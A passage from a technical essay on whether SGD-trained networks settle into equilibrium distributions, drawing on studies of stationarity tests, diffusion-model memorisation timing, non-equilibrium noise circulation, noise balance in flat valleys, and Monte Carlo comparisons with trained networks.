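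A network that fails the test is not in a stationary state, but one that passes may not be in one either. Yaida calls such relations "necessary but not sufficient". One reason is that the test sums over all the weights, and the steep directions dominate the sum. Suppose a loss has 100 directions with curvature 1 and a million with curvature 0.000001, and that the variance of the noise in each direction is proportional to its curvature, as Kunin and colleagues assume. Once settled, each direction contributes to both sides of the relation in proportion to its curvature, so the million flat directions together contribute 1% as much as the 100 steep ones. If the steep directions have settled and the flat ones are still where they started, at their minima, the two sides differ by just under 1%. This network would count as stationary under Yaida's rule, although 99.99% of its directions have not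 settled.

A stationary distribution can still depend on where training started. Gradient descent on the full dataset can stop at any local minimum, where it passes the test because both sides are zero, but which minimum it reaches depends on where it began. Yaida expects something similar for noisy training at low learning rates, with separate stationary distributions forming around different minima and merging only when the rate rises. Yaida concludes that a stationary state in machine learning generally depends on part of the training history as well as on the settings.

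Some networks have no stationary state. With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, a network that classifies every training example correctly can usually lower its loss further by enlarging its weights, so the weights grow without limit.

### Weights that keep travelling

Kunin and colleagues tracked the weights of networks whose performance had already levelled off. They took five standard image classifiers fully trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and trained them for 10 more epochs at their final settings. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. That power is 1 in an ordinary random walk, but here it could be higher or lower depending on the learning rate, batch size and momentum.

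Continued growth in the distance the weights travel doesn't by itself rule out a stationary distribution. The weights still fluctuate along a direction that has settled, so their squared distance from any earlier position along it grows until it reaches twice the variance of the fluctuations. This takes longer in flatter directions, so in a network with a wide range of curvatures, the total distance can keep growing for a very long time even if the distribution never changes. Kunin and colleagues assume a stationary distribution around a single minimum in the theory they use to explain the growth.

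Their settings also make it unlikely that the distance levelled off. They trained the ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.0001 with momentum of 0.9, which multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten. Ten epochs are about 50,000 steps, which is long enough for the weights to settle only in directions with curvature well above 0.02. Their weight decay would take about 10 million steps to erase a weight's starting value.

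Kunin and colleagues fitted one constant to one ResNet-18 run and used it to predict the step length at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The predictions matched closely, which they take as a strong sign that the network stayed in the same bowl. They also found that at higher learning rates, distance grew as a smaller power of the number of steps, because the weights oscillate more and successive steps partly cancel. So a network can move far without leaving the region its early training led to, and raising the learning rate does not reliably make it move further.

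### A solved model with two phases

*Connecting NTK and NNGP* (Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2023) analyses a network simple enough to follow all the way to equilibrium. The network is extremely wide and trains on a fixed set of examples with a squared-error loss and noise of equal strength in every direction, at temperature T. The weights start with variance σ₀². Without training data, noise and weight decay would gradually bring that variance to σ².

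When T is small, training has two phases. At first the gradient of the loss is much stronger than the noise and the weight decay, so training is nearly deterministic and reaches a low training error in a time that does not depend on T. By then the remaining gradient is as weak as the noise, so the weights start to wander among the many solutions that fit the training data, and they approach the Gibbs distribution over a time proportional to 1/T. Two older theories, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), describe the ends of the first and second phases respectively.

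The network forgets its starting point only in the second phase. Without data, the correlation between a weight's initial value and its value at time t is

σ₀² × exp(−Tt/σ²)

If σ = 1 and T = 0.001, 99% of the correlation with the initialization remains at time 10, 37% at time 1,000 and less than 1% at time 5,000. During the first phase, fitting the training labels removes part of the initial function. But without noise, the network's outputs on new inputs stay correlated with those of the untrained network, however long training continues.

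Predictions on new inputs change during the second phase, even though the training loss stays close to zero throughout. Avidan and colleagues calculated the effect for networks that use an S-shaped activation function to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. With a small σ₀ and a large σ, accuracy was 10% better at equilibrium than at the end of the first phase. With a large σ₀ and a small σ, it was 12% better at the end of the first phase, which favors stopping there. These figures are for the average prediction of many networks. With ReLU activation, the two variances do not affect accuracy at the end of either phase, but they can still make it rise and fall in between.

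An equilibrium formula can therefore be exactly right about where training would eventually end up but wrong about the network an engineer has when training stops. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs at the first epoch without errors, so in effect they compared networks near the end of the first phase with a formula for the end of the second. They found a close match, which means the two can be nearly the same, but the calculations for CIFAR-10 show that this isn't always so.

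Real networks may not have such a second phase, because batch noise can vanish once a network fits every example. Very wide networks of this type also change their hidden features only slightly during training.

### An objective whose optimum is a copy

In that model, stopping early changes accuracy by about a tenth. In image generators, it can decide whether the product is of any use.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise they added. With a finite set of training images, mathematicians can write down the best possible prediction. It assigns each training image i a probability of being the original behind the noisy image:

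pᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ²/(2v))

Here v is the variance of the noise and dᵢ is the distance from the noisy image to training image i, after scaling the training image to match. The generator then moves the noisy image towards the average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the squared distances to two images are 10 and 11. The nearer image is only 1.6 times as probable as the other when v is 1, but about 22,000 times as probable when v has fallen to 0.05. Each move towards the nearer image also makes it more probable relative to the other, so the process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

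Someone who predicted a diffusion model's behaviour from its loss alone would therefore expect it only to copy its training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from failing to reach the optimum of the training objective. Well-known image generators reproduce some of their training images, but most of their output is new.

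This shows that the lowest loss does not predict the trained network, but the network could still be at equilibrium. At a positive temperature, smooth functions that do not copy the training data could be favored despite a slightly higher loss, because they occupy more of weight space. Testing this explanation requires checking whether the network still produces original outputs as training continues.

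### Stopping before the copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training often doesn't run long enough for the starting point to stop mattering. They trained a U-Net, a standard image-generation network, on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if the nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

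A network with 4 million weights produced good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n, and began to copy its training images after about 300n steps. With 1,000 training images, its output was therefore both good and original between roughly 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 this period would last until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330, the network would start copying before it produced good images. With the largest training set, the losses on training and test images were still close after 11 million steps.

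At Bonnaire and colleagues' usual batch size of 512, a network has seen each image about 150,000 times after 300n steps. They also trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, so that after any given number of steps, all the networks had seen each of their images the same number of times. Larger datasets still delayed copying in proportion to their size, so differences in repetition don't explain the delay.

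Doubling the network's width, which quadrupled the number of weights, halved both the time until it produced good images and the time until it began copying. The smallest dataset that leaves a useful gap between those two times therefore hardly changed.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the optimal function. This function has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and fine ripples that depend on the particular images in the training set. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. More training images make the ripples more irregular, so they take longer to learn.

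They confirmed the two time scales in a solvable model in which only the last layer of the network trains. Each direction settles in a time inversely proportional to an eigenvalue, which corresponds to the curvature in 1/(ηh), and the eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. Along the directions with large eigenvalues, the network learns what all the images have in common, in a time that does not depend on n. Along those with small eigenvalues, it memorises, in a time proportional to n. The unsettled directions matter here, because the model is useful only because they have not settled.

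With enough training images, a network of a given size can no longer represent the ripples, and Bonnaire and colleagues expect it not to copy however long it trains. With fewer images, the network produces original images only for a while before it starts copying, and an equilibrium formula would miss that stage. The evidence comes from 32 × 32 pixel images and networks with 1 to 16 million weights. Bonnaire and colleagues used SGD with momentum for the faces, whereas most diffusion models train with Adam. On artificial data, Adam gave the same two time scales in far fewer steps.

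### Limits that come from the network

Kamb and Ganguli look for the cause in the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image. This favours local functions, meaning each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, and equivariant functions, meaning shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible prediction of the noise under these two restrictions. The formula is nearly the same as before, but it compares the patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in any training image.

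Distant parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. In the simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image. Without the restrictions, the optimum can produce only those two images, but with 3 × 3 pixel patches it can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

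Researchers tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same initial noise and comparing the resulting images one by one. In the median case, the formula explained between 89% and 96% of the variation in the network's image, depending on the architecture and the dataset (digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs or faces). For one type of network trained on faces, a version of the formula without equivariance matched best, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

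The formula reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, which is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have. The formula is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the formula explained 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the unrestricted optimum.

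Few other theories predict individual outputs of a trained network this well. This one uses the loss, the data and two general restrictions, and its only input from the trained networks is the patch size at each stage of generation. Kamb and Ganguli measured this size and found that it shrinks as the noise is removed.

That measurement complicates the explanation. In their ResNet, the architecture limits each pixel to a region of at most 17 × 17 in a 32 × 32 image. But their U-Net can draw on the whole image, so something other than the architecture must have made it act locally. A 2025 paper by Lukoianov and colleagues, listed in the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), attributes the locality to image statistics in its title. Limited training time may also explain it, because the U-Nets that Bonnaire and colleagues trained eventually copied small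 datasets. If their figure of 300 steps per image also held for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, copying would start only after about 15 million steps.

If the architecture prevents copying, a formula for the restricted optimum will remain correct even when the network converges fully, but if limited training time prevents it, the formula will fail once training has gone on long enough. Someone could find out which explanation is right by training the same U-Net on a small dataset for millions of steps and checking whether its images drift from the mosaic towards the copies.

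### How long language models train

Developers do not train language models to convergence. Many now train well past the compute-optimal point, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use than a large one. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, that is 60,000 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 20 in a compute-optimal run. Even then, if the loss follows a power law in the amount of data, it keeps falling, more and more slowly, without reaching a plateau. A loss curve that flattens at the end may not show that the weights have settled, because developers have usually lowered the learning rate by then, which slows the weights regardless.

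Language models train for fewer steps than the amount of text suggests, because each step uses so much of it. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, or about 230,000 steps. Some of Sadrtdinov and colleagues' small image classifiers had still not settled after 1.6 million steps, about seven times as many.

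Weight decay gives a rough estimate of how much of the initial weights survives training. Moonshot used a learning rate of 0.0002 for most of the run and a weight decay of 0.1, so each step shrank the weights by 0.002%, which reduces the initial values by about 63% every 50,000 steps. Allowing for the lower learning rates towards the end, about 2% of each initial value remained when training finished. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such settings, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for the strongest models of 2026.

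By this measure alone, training had largely erased Kimi K2's initial weights. But initial weights also influence which features form early in training, and as long as those features reduce the loss, the gradient rebuilds them as fast as weight decay erodes them. The initial weights can therefore still affect the network after their original values are gone.

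## Whether the settled state is determined by the loss

Even if training runs until the distribution over the weights stops changing, that distribution might not be the Gibbs distribution of the loss.

The Gibbs formula for the settled state requires noise of equal strength in every direction, but the noise in SGD comes from differences between training examples. If every example gives the same gradient for one weight but different gradients for another, the noise affects only the second weight.

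### Two weights and four kinds of noise

Let the weights be x and y, and let the loss be ½x² + 5y². The curvature is 1 along x and 10 along y, so the curvature matrix is H = diag(1, 10). Let D be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and let T = η/(2S) for learning rate η and batch size S. The noise then has covariance 2TD per unit of time.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weights in the stationary state. Drift shrinks it at the rate HΣ + ΣH, and noise adds 2TD. These must balance:

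HΣ + ΣH = 2TD

Since H is diagonal, each entry has a simple solution, Σᵢⱼ = 2TDᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ), where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i.

| Noise matrix D | Variance of x | Variance of y | Average loss | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | T | T/10 | T | None |
| H | T | T | 5.5T | None |
| H² | T | 10T | 50.5T | None |
| 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 off it | T | T/10 | T | Clockwise |

When D is the identity, the result is the Gibbs distribution. The weights vary less in the steep direction, as they should.

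When D = H, the noise is ten times as strong along y, which exactly cancels the greater steepness. The weights form a round cloud with probability proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/(2T)). This is a Gibbs distribution for ½x² + ½y² rather than the real loss. Using the real loss in the formula would underestimate the typical displacement of y by a factor of about 3.2.

However, no probability circulates in this state. The probability flow is −Hθp − TD∇p, where p is the probability density and θ is the vector of the two weights. For the round cloud, ∇p = −θp/T, so when D = H the two terms cancel at every point, and detailed balance holds even though the noise is uneven.

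Circulation appears when the errors in the two gradients are correlated, as in the last row. The covariance of x and y is then T/11, and the weights sweep out an average area of 9T/22, or about 0.41T, clockwise per unit of time. For comparison, the ellipse one standard deviation from the minimum has an area of about 0.95T. In a bowl like this one, circulation is absent exactly when the matrix HD is symmetric, that is, when noise and curvature have the same principal axes. In the last row, HD is not symmetric because it has 0.5 above the diagonal and 5 below it.

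Heat flow is a physical analogy for the difference. With D = H, the x direction has temperature T and the y direction 10T, but the loss does not couple them, so no heat flows between them. With correlated noise, the diagonal x = y has temperature 1.5T and the diagonal x = −y has temperature 0.5T. The bowl is not aligned with these diagonals, so it couples them, and something like heat flows between them.

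The average loss is T whether the noise is uniform or correlated, so the circulation can't be detected from a loss curve. It can't be detected with Yaida's test for stationarity either, because all four kinds of noise pass. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, point out that adding up the diagonal entries of the balance equation gives Yaida's relation.

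### Does uneven noise force the weights to circulate?

The best-known argument that SGD settles out of equilibrium comes from Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*. They assume that the distribution over weights has a single stationary state, and define a potential Φ by writing that state as exp(−Φ/T). They then split the average motion of the weights into a part determined by Φ and a remainder, j, which circulates. They assume that j carries as much into any small region as out of it.

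They prove that SGD steadily lowers a free energy, the average of Φ minus T times the entropy, and reaches its minimum in the stationary state. Φ takes the place of the loss in this free energy, and they also prove that the two match only if the noise is uniform.

The important claim is that Φ and the loss differ. The free-energy part is weaker than it sounds. Any stationary distribution has a potential in this sense, since Φ is its negative logarithm, rescaled. And for any random process without memory, the mismatch between its current distribution and a stationary one never grows.

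Chaudhari and Soatto go further and say that j cannot be zero when the noise is uneven, so that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops. The example with D = H contradicts this, because Φ is ½x² + ½y² and D∇Φ equals the gradient of the loss, so j is zero. The example also satisfies the condition for detailed balance in their appendix. Uneven noise changes the potential, but circulation also requires a mismatch between the noise and the curvature.

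Noise with D close to H is realistic. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that the noise covariance approximates the curvature matrix near a minimum, and they derive the same round cloud. The two match exactly only if the loss is a log-probability and the model fits the true source of the data perfectly. Wu and colleagues also expect detailed balance to fail when the approximation doesn't hold.

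Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements leave little doubt that the noise is uneven. In image classifiers with up to about 27,000 weights, the rank of D was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. They counted only directions in which the noise exceeds a small numerical threshold, so the other directions have little or no noise. The pattern of noise strengths hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end. This unevenness rules out the Gibbs distribution of the stated loss for these networks, but it does not establish circulation, which need not occur if the few noisy directions are also principal axes of the curvature.

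They looked for loops by training a network with 16 hidden units on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They ran it for 100,000 epochs, discarded the first 1,000 and saved the weights after every epoch. If the weights followed Brownian motion, their changes from one epoch to the next would contain all frequencies equally. The measured changes had extra low-frequency components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals.

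This is weak evidence for circulation, because other explanations fit too. Weights stay correlated for a long time along any shallow direction, even in equilibrium. The size of the full gradient also fell about threefold during the run, so the network may still have been learning, and a slow drift would produce slow components. Chaudhari and Soatto also report training their networks with momentum of 0.9, which can make weights overshoot and swing back, as a pendulum in still air does even at thermal equilibrium.

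They also give an example in which the weights circle a saddle point, far from any minimum. But they built it by adding a rotating force to a gradient, and the sum is not the gradient of any loss. The example shows what strong circulation can do, but it isn't evidence that training produces such circulation.

### Measuring the currents

Adhikari and colleagues measured circulation directly in two small models by adding up the area that pairs of weights sweep out during training. One model had seven weights and fitted a curve to 200 points, and the other was a linear classifier with 490 weights for handwritten digits. Over tens of millions of training steps or more, the measured circulation closely matched what they had calculated from the curvature and the noise.

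They also measured entropy production, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a stretch of training and the probability of the same stretch in reverse. At equilibrium it is zero, because every stretch is as probable as its reverse. In the two-weight example with correlated noise, it averages 27/11, or about 2.45, per unit of time, so a typical stretch of that length is roughly 12 times as probable as its reverse. This result does not depend on temperature, so lowering the learning rate reduces the spread of the weights but does not bring them closer to equilibrium in this sense.

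Individual stretches can have negative entropy production, but an exact rule limits how often this happens. If σ is the entropy production of a stretch, the average of exp(−σ) must be 1. Adhikari and colleagues found averages within 0.02% of 1 for the curve-fitting network and within 2% for the digit classifier. This is good evidence that these models settled into a non-equilibrium steady state. But both models are far simpler than a modern network, and the loss has only one minimum in each.

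Their most practical result concerns how batches are drawn, which the usual formula for temperature leaves out. Theorists often assume that SGD draws each batch independently, but engineers usually shuffle the dataset and go through it once per epoch, so most of the errors cancel by the end of the epoch. In a direction with curvature h, the remaining noise is about (ηnh)²/12 times the noise from independent batches, where n is the number of steps per epoch. If ηnh is 0.1, this factor is less than a thousandth, and in a direction with a tenth of the curvature it is a hundred times smaller still. In both models, shuffling reduced the variances of the weights by about four orders of magnitude, with the learning rate and batch size unchanged. It also moved the centre of the distribution slightly away from the minimum of the loss.

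Shuffling therefore makes the noise even more uneven and leaves the weights almost still in the flat directions. In equilibrium, weights vary most where the loss is flattest. Feng and Tu had earlier found the opposite in networks trained with SGD, and Adhikari and colleagues found it again. They also showed that this reversal can occur without circulation, using what they call the earthquake model. At each step, it shifts the whole loss surface by a random amount and computes the gradient on the shifted surface. Near a minimum, the shift produces noise with D proportional to H², as in the table's third row, so the weights vary most in the steep directions even though no current flows.

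### Noise that chooses a point in a flat valley

The noise changes how weights spread around a minimum, and it can also determine which of several solutions with exactly the same loss the network reaches. In a network that multiplies its input by u and then by w, only the product uw affects the output, so u = 2, w = 0.5 and u = w = 1 give the same function.

Let s be the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product. The gradient is sw for u and su for w, so one step gives

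new u = u − ηsw, new w = w − ηsu

Squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel:

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²s²) × old (u² − w²)

For small steps, the difference between u² and w² shrinks whenever s is not zero, whether s is positive or negative. Without batch noise, s reaches zero at the minimum and the difference stops changing. With batch noise, s keeps fluctuating and the difference keeps shrinking until u² = w². If η = 0.1, s is typically about 1, and the network starts at u = 2 and w = 0.5, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step, so u² and w² are almost equal after 1,000 steps.

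*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) proves a general version called the law of balance. It applies whenever scaling one group of weights up and another down leaves the loss unchanged, as in networks with ReLU activation. In general, SGD equalises the gradient noise of the two groups rather than their sizes. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, the noise terms balanced exactly, but the sizes balanced only approximately.

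With uniform noise, by contrast, the Gibbs distribution spreads evenly over every ratio of u to w on a logarithmic scale, so without weight decay it cannot be normalized and the weights wander along the valley forever. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a poor way to sample from a Bayesian posterior, since it ends up on a thin slice of weight space to which the posterior assigns zero probability. This is compatible with the match that Mingard and colleagues found, because they compared functions rather than weights, and every point in the valley computes the same function.

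But noise can change the function as well. Ziyin and colleagues solved for the stationary distribution of such a network exactly, within the usual continuous approximation to SGD. If the input x is a standard normal variable and the target is x plus independent unit-variance noise, the loss is lowest at uw = 1. In this case, according to their formula, the most probable value of uw is about 1 − 3η/S when η/S is small, and above η/S = 1/3 the network settles at uw = 0 and learns nothing.

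The collapse happens because each step multiplies the weights by a random factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.6, it averages 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 0.9. Strong noise can therefore shrink the weights to zero even when the average gradient pushes them up. The continuous approximation may be inaccurate at learning rates this high, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

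Once both weights are exactly zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, so they stay there. The network therefore has at least two stationary states when η/S is below the threshold, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. The dynamics are not ergodic, and they violate Chaudhari and Soatto's assumption of a unique stationary state.

Starting weights can matter in a less extreme way if the network adds up several such pathways. Each step multiplies u + w by the same factor, 1 − ηs, in every pathway. When two pathways have weights of the same sign, the ratio between their contributions therefore settles permanently at a value fixed by the starting weights. With three or more weights per pathway, however, continued noise evens out the contributions of pathways that remain active. Depth gives a head start more influence during noiseless training, but in this model it also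 lets noise erase the head start later. Ziyin and colleagues describe their model as minimal, and no one has an exact solution for a realistic network.

### How much does broken detailed balance matter?

An algorithm can violate detailed balance and still behave almost exactly like a thermal system. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023). The task was to colour the points of a random network with five colours so that no two linked points match, and the energy was the number of links between points of the same colour.

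The Metropolis algorithm, the standard thermal method, proposes a random change of colour and accepts it if the energy does not rise. If the energy would rise by ΔE, it accepts the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T). This rule satisfies detailed balance by design. Angelini and colleagues compared Metropolis with an algorithm, modelled on SGD, that computes the energy on only a random fraction B of the links and accepts a change if that energy does not rise.

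The algorithm violates detailed balance, which requires the ratio of a change's probability to that of its reverse to depend only on the difference in energy. When B = 0.92, the algorithm accepts a change that breaks one link and repairs none only if it leaves out that link, which happens with probability 0.08. It always accepts the reverse, so the ratio is 0.08. A change that breaks two links and repairs one also raises the energy by 1, but its ratio is 0.14 by Angelini and colleagues' formula.

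At T = 0.49, the Metropolis algorithm has a ratio of 0.13 for both changes. Angelini and colleagues matched this temperature to B = 0.92 by comparing the energy at which the two algorithms first levelled off. After that single adjustment, the rest of the energy curve agreed closely, as did the average time each algorithm took to find the hidden solution. The algorithms also behaved alike at lower temperatures, where both got stuck and kept ageing like glass. The violations seem to average out over many different changes.

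This is encouraging but indirect evidence for neural networks. The puzzle has discrete variables, the algorithm changes them one at a time, and each batch contains about nine tenths of the data, compared with a tiny fraction in ordinary training. Angelini and colleagues leave continuous problems to later work.

Engineers can also nearly restore equilibrium by adding uniform noise. In the two-weight example with correlated gradients, adding uniform noise nine times as strong as each weight's existing noise reduces entropy production from 2.45 to about 0.02 per unit of time. But it also raises the temperature tenfold, so engineers would have to reduce all the noise, both original and added, to return to the original temperature.

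Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) handles this with small steps. At each step, the variance of the added noise is proportional to the learning rate η and the variance of the batch noise is proportional to η², so when η is small enough, the added noise dominates and the distribution of the weights approaches the Gibbs distribution. Adhikari and colleagues designed a version for shuffled batches that also corrects for the shift in the centre. For a model with three weights, they calculated that cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the mismatch with the target distribution by a factor of about 100 for SGLD and about a million for their version. Without the correction, their version was barely better than SGLD.

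These methods are useful for sampling, but they don't show that ordinary training is thermal. Chaudhari and Soatto note that adding noise to gradients tends to work poorly in practice, whereas noise from small batches helps. A Gibbs formula that holds for SGLD may therefore be of little use for predicting a network trained in the usual way.

### Predicting from an effective objective

If training does not follow the stated loss, one can try to work out what it does follow. The simplest correction comes from the size of the steps. Gradient descent moves in a straight line for a distance set by η, while the slope changes along the way. A smooth path that ends in the same place must follow a slightly different gradient:

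∇L + (η/2)H∇L

Since the gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, this is the gradient of

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

For example, with a curvature h of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.01, one gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9. Over the same time, a smooth path on the original loss multiplies it by 0.9048, and a smooth path on the corrected loss multiplies it by 0.9003. The correction is accurate only while ηh is small. When steps are large enough to make the weights oscillate, central flows replace it.

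The added term is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, so it can't choose between two minima. Batch noise supplies another term that can. The effective loss that Adhikari and colleagues derive for shuffled batches, converted to the same smooth path, also contains

(η/4S) × (total variance of the single-example gradients)

In the network with two multiplied weights, this variance is proportional to u² + w², which for a fixed product is smallest when u and w are equal in size. The term pulls the weights towards balance at exactly the rate that the step-by-step calculation gave. Physicists call such a pull, like the one that contracts a stretched rubber band, an entropic force because it comes from fluctuations and not from a slope in the energy. Huang and Deng describe a general bias of SGD towards low gradient variance and connect it to SGD's tendency to find flat minima.

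An effective objective can also depend on temperature. For a single weight x with noise of strength D(x), setting the flow of probability to zero gives a potential of

∫(L′/D) dx + T log D

The last term makes noisy regions less probable, in proportion to 1/D, because the weight leaves them sooner. Chaudhari and Soatto say that Φ depends only on the architecture and the dataset. That is true in the two-weight example, where the noise is the same everywhere, but here Φ also depends on the learning rate and the batch size, through T.

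This is still prediction from the objective if one calculates the correction from the loss, the data, the architecture and the training settings, since none of that requires looking inside the trained network. The prediction does need more information than the loss. Two engineers with the same loss and learning rate can have different effective objectives because only one of them shuffles the data. It is no longer prediction from the objective if one infers Φ from where finished runs ended up, or measures D in the network whose behaviour is being predicted.

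Φ is also hard to calculate. For a network with a million weights, D has 10¹² entries at every point in weight space, and when probability circulates, finding Φ generally means solving an equation over that whole space. The short formulas avoid this by assuming small steps or a symmetry. They also can't supply information about the starting weights that the noise never erases. In Ziyin and colleagues' network with two weights per pathway, even a perfect effective objective doesn't determine the split between pathways, so predicting it requires knowing the starting weights.

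## Whether a single run finds the solutions that occupy the most volume

Engineers usually train one network, so even if training settled into a Gibbs distribution, they would have only a single draw from it. Equilibrium formulas can predict that network's behaviour only if something connects one run to the distribution as a whole. Physicists have the same problem with gases, because a flask of gas is in only one microstate at a time.

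### Two justifications in physics

The older explanation is ergodicity. If the fraction of time a gas spends in each region of its state space equals that region's equilibrium probability, an average over time equals an average over the equilibrium distribution. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that this holds for almost every starting state, provided the state space does not split into parts that the motion never connects. On this account, a pressure gauge shows the equilibrium value because each reading averages over a very long time by molecular standards.

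The main objection is that no measurement lasts nearly long enough. Suppose we record only which half of a flask each of its 10²² gas molecules is in. The number of possible arrangements has about 3 × 10²¹ digits. If every molecule changed sides a thousand times a second, the gas would still pass through fewer than 10⁴³ arrangements in the age of the universe. Earman and Rédei (1996), in *Why Ergodic Theory Does Not Explain the Success of Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, add that many systems that equilibrium formulas describe well are probably not ergodic.

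Many authors therefore prefer an account based on typicality, which goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann. Nearly all the microstates of a gas look alike at large scale. The share of molecules in the left half differs from one half by more than one ten-billionth in fewer than one in 10⁸⁸ of the arrangements above. So the gas doesn't have to visit all its states, as long as it is in a typical one. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (Goldstein, 2001) defends this view.

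Critics reply that counting states does not show which states a system will reach. If the molecules of a gas all start at the same speed and never collide, they keep that speed forever, even though speeds vary widely in nearly all states with the same total energy. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, argues that explaining the approach to equilibrium also requires facts about the dynamics.

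### Which justification could apply to training

Training cannot be ergodic over the whole of weight space in any practical time. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights and was trained for roughly 230,000 steps. Each step moved the weights along one line, so the entire path lies in a subspace of at most about 230,000 of the trillion dimensions.

Much of this failure is harmless, because many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, and a layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. A run that visits only one of these equivalent settings misses nothing about the function, just as swapping two identical molecules in a gas doesn't change its pressure. Huang and Deng attribute the long connected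 valleys in the loss surface to these symmetries.

Because of symmetry, a run need not visit every copy of the same function. But different functions can also fit the data, and training still determines which one the run finds. A prediction based on typical solutions is justified only if nearly all low-loss solutions share the property of interest and training does not favour the exceptions. Researchers can test both conditions by comparing trained networks with networks sampled from the equilibrium distribution.

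### A very long Monte Carlo run

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* for a ResNet-20 image classifier and a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding without friction over the loss surface. The particle periodically gets a new random velocity, and an accept-or-reject step corrects numerical errors. In the long run, this samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, which is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1.

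On CIFAR-10, the method took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the full training set to draw each sample, and the whole experiment used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The researchers ran three independent chains, each from a different random start, and checked whether one chain explored as wide a range of solutions as all three together.

A single chain showed nearly the full variety of predictions. For each quantity, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance across all the chains with the average variance within one, so a ratio of 1 means that a single chain varies as much as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most individual weights showed no sign of a problem either, but the ratio was very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different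 parts of weight space. Symmetry would lead one to expect this kind of failure, which is harmless. However, they acknowledge that no test can rule out a large region that none of the chains found.

SGD found networks that differed noticeably from these samples. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions of one chain agreed with those of the other two on 94.0% of test images, while a single SGD network agreed with the chains on 85.5%. Part of this difference comes from averaging, since the Monte Carlo predictions combine hundreds of networks. An average of 50 SGD networks agreed with the chains on 91.5% of images and was 88.5% accurate, close to the 89.6% of the Monte Carlo average.

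The gap was wider on images unlike the training data. On test images corrupted with blur, noise and other distortions, accuracy was 70.9% for the Monte Carlo average, 71.0% for a single SGD network and 77.0% for the average of 50. Sampling at a lower temperature made the Monte Carlo networks more robust. So even when a nearly perfect equilibrium sample is a good guide to a trained network's accuracy on familiar data, it can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on unfamiliar data.

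### Measuring the volume around one network

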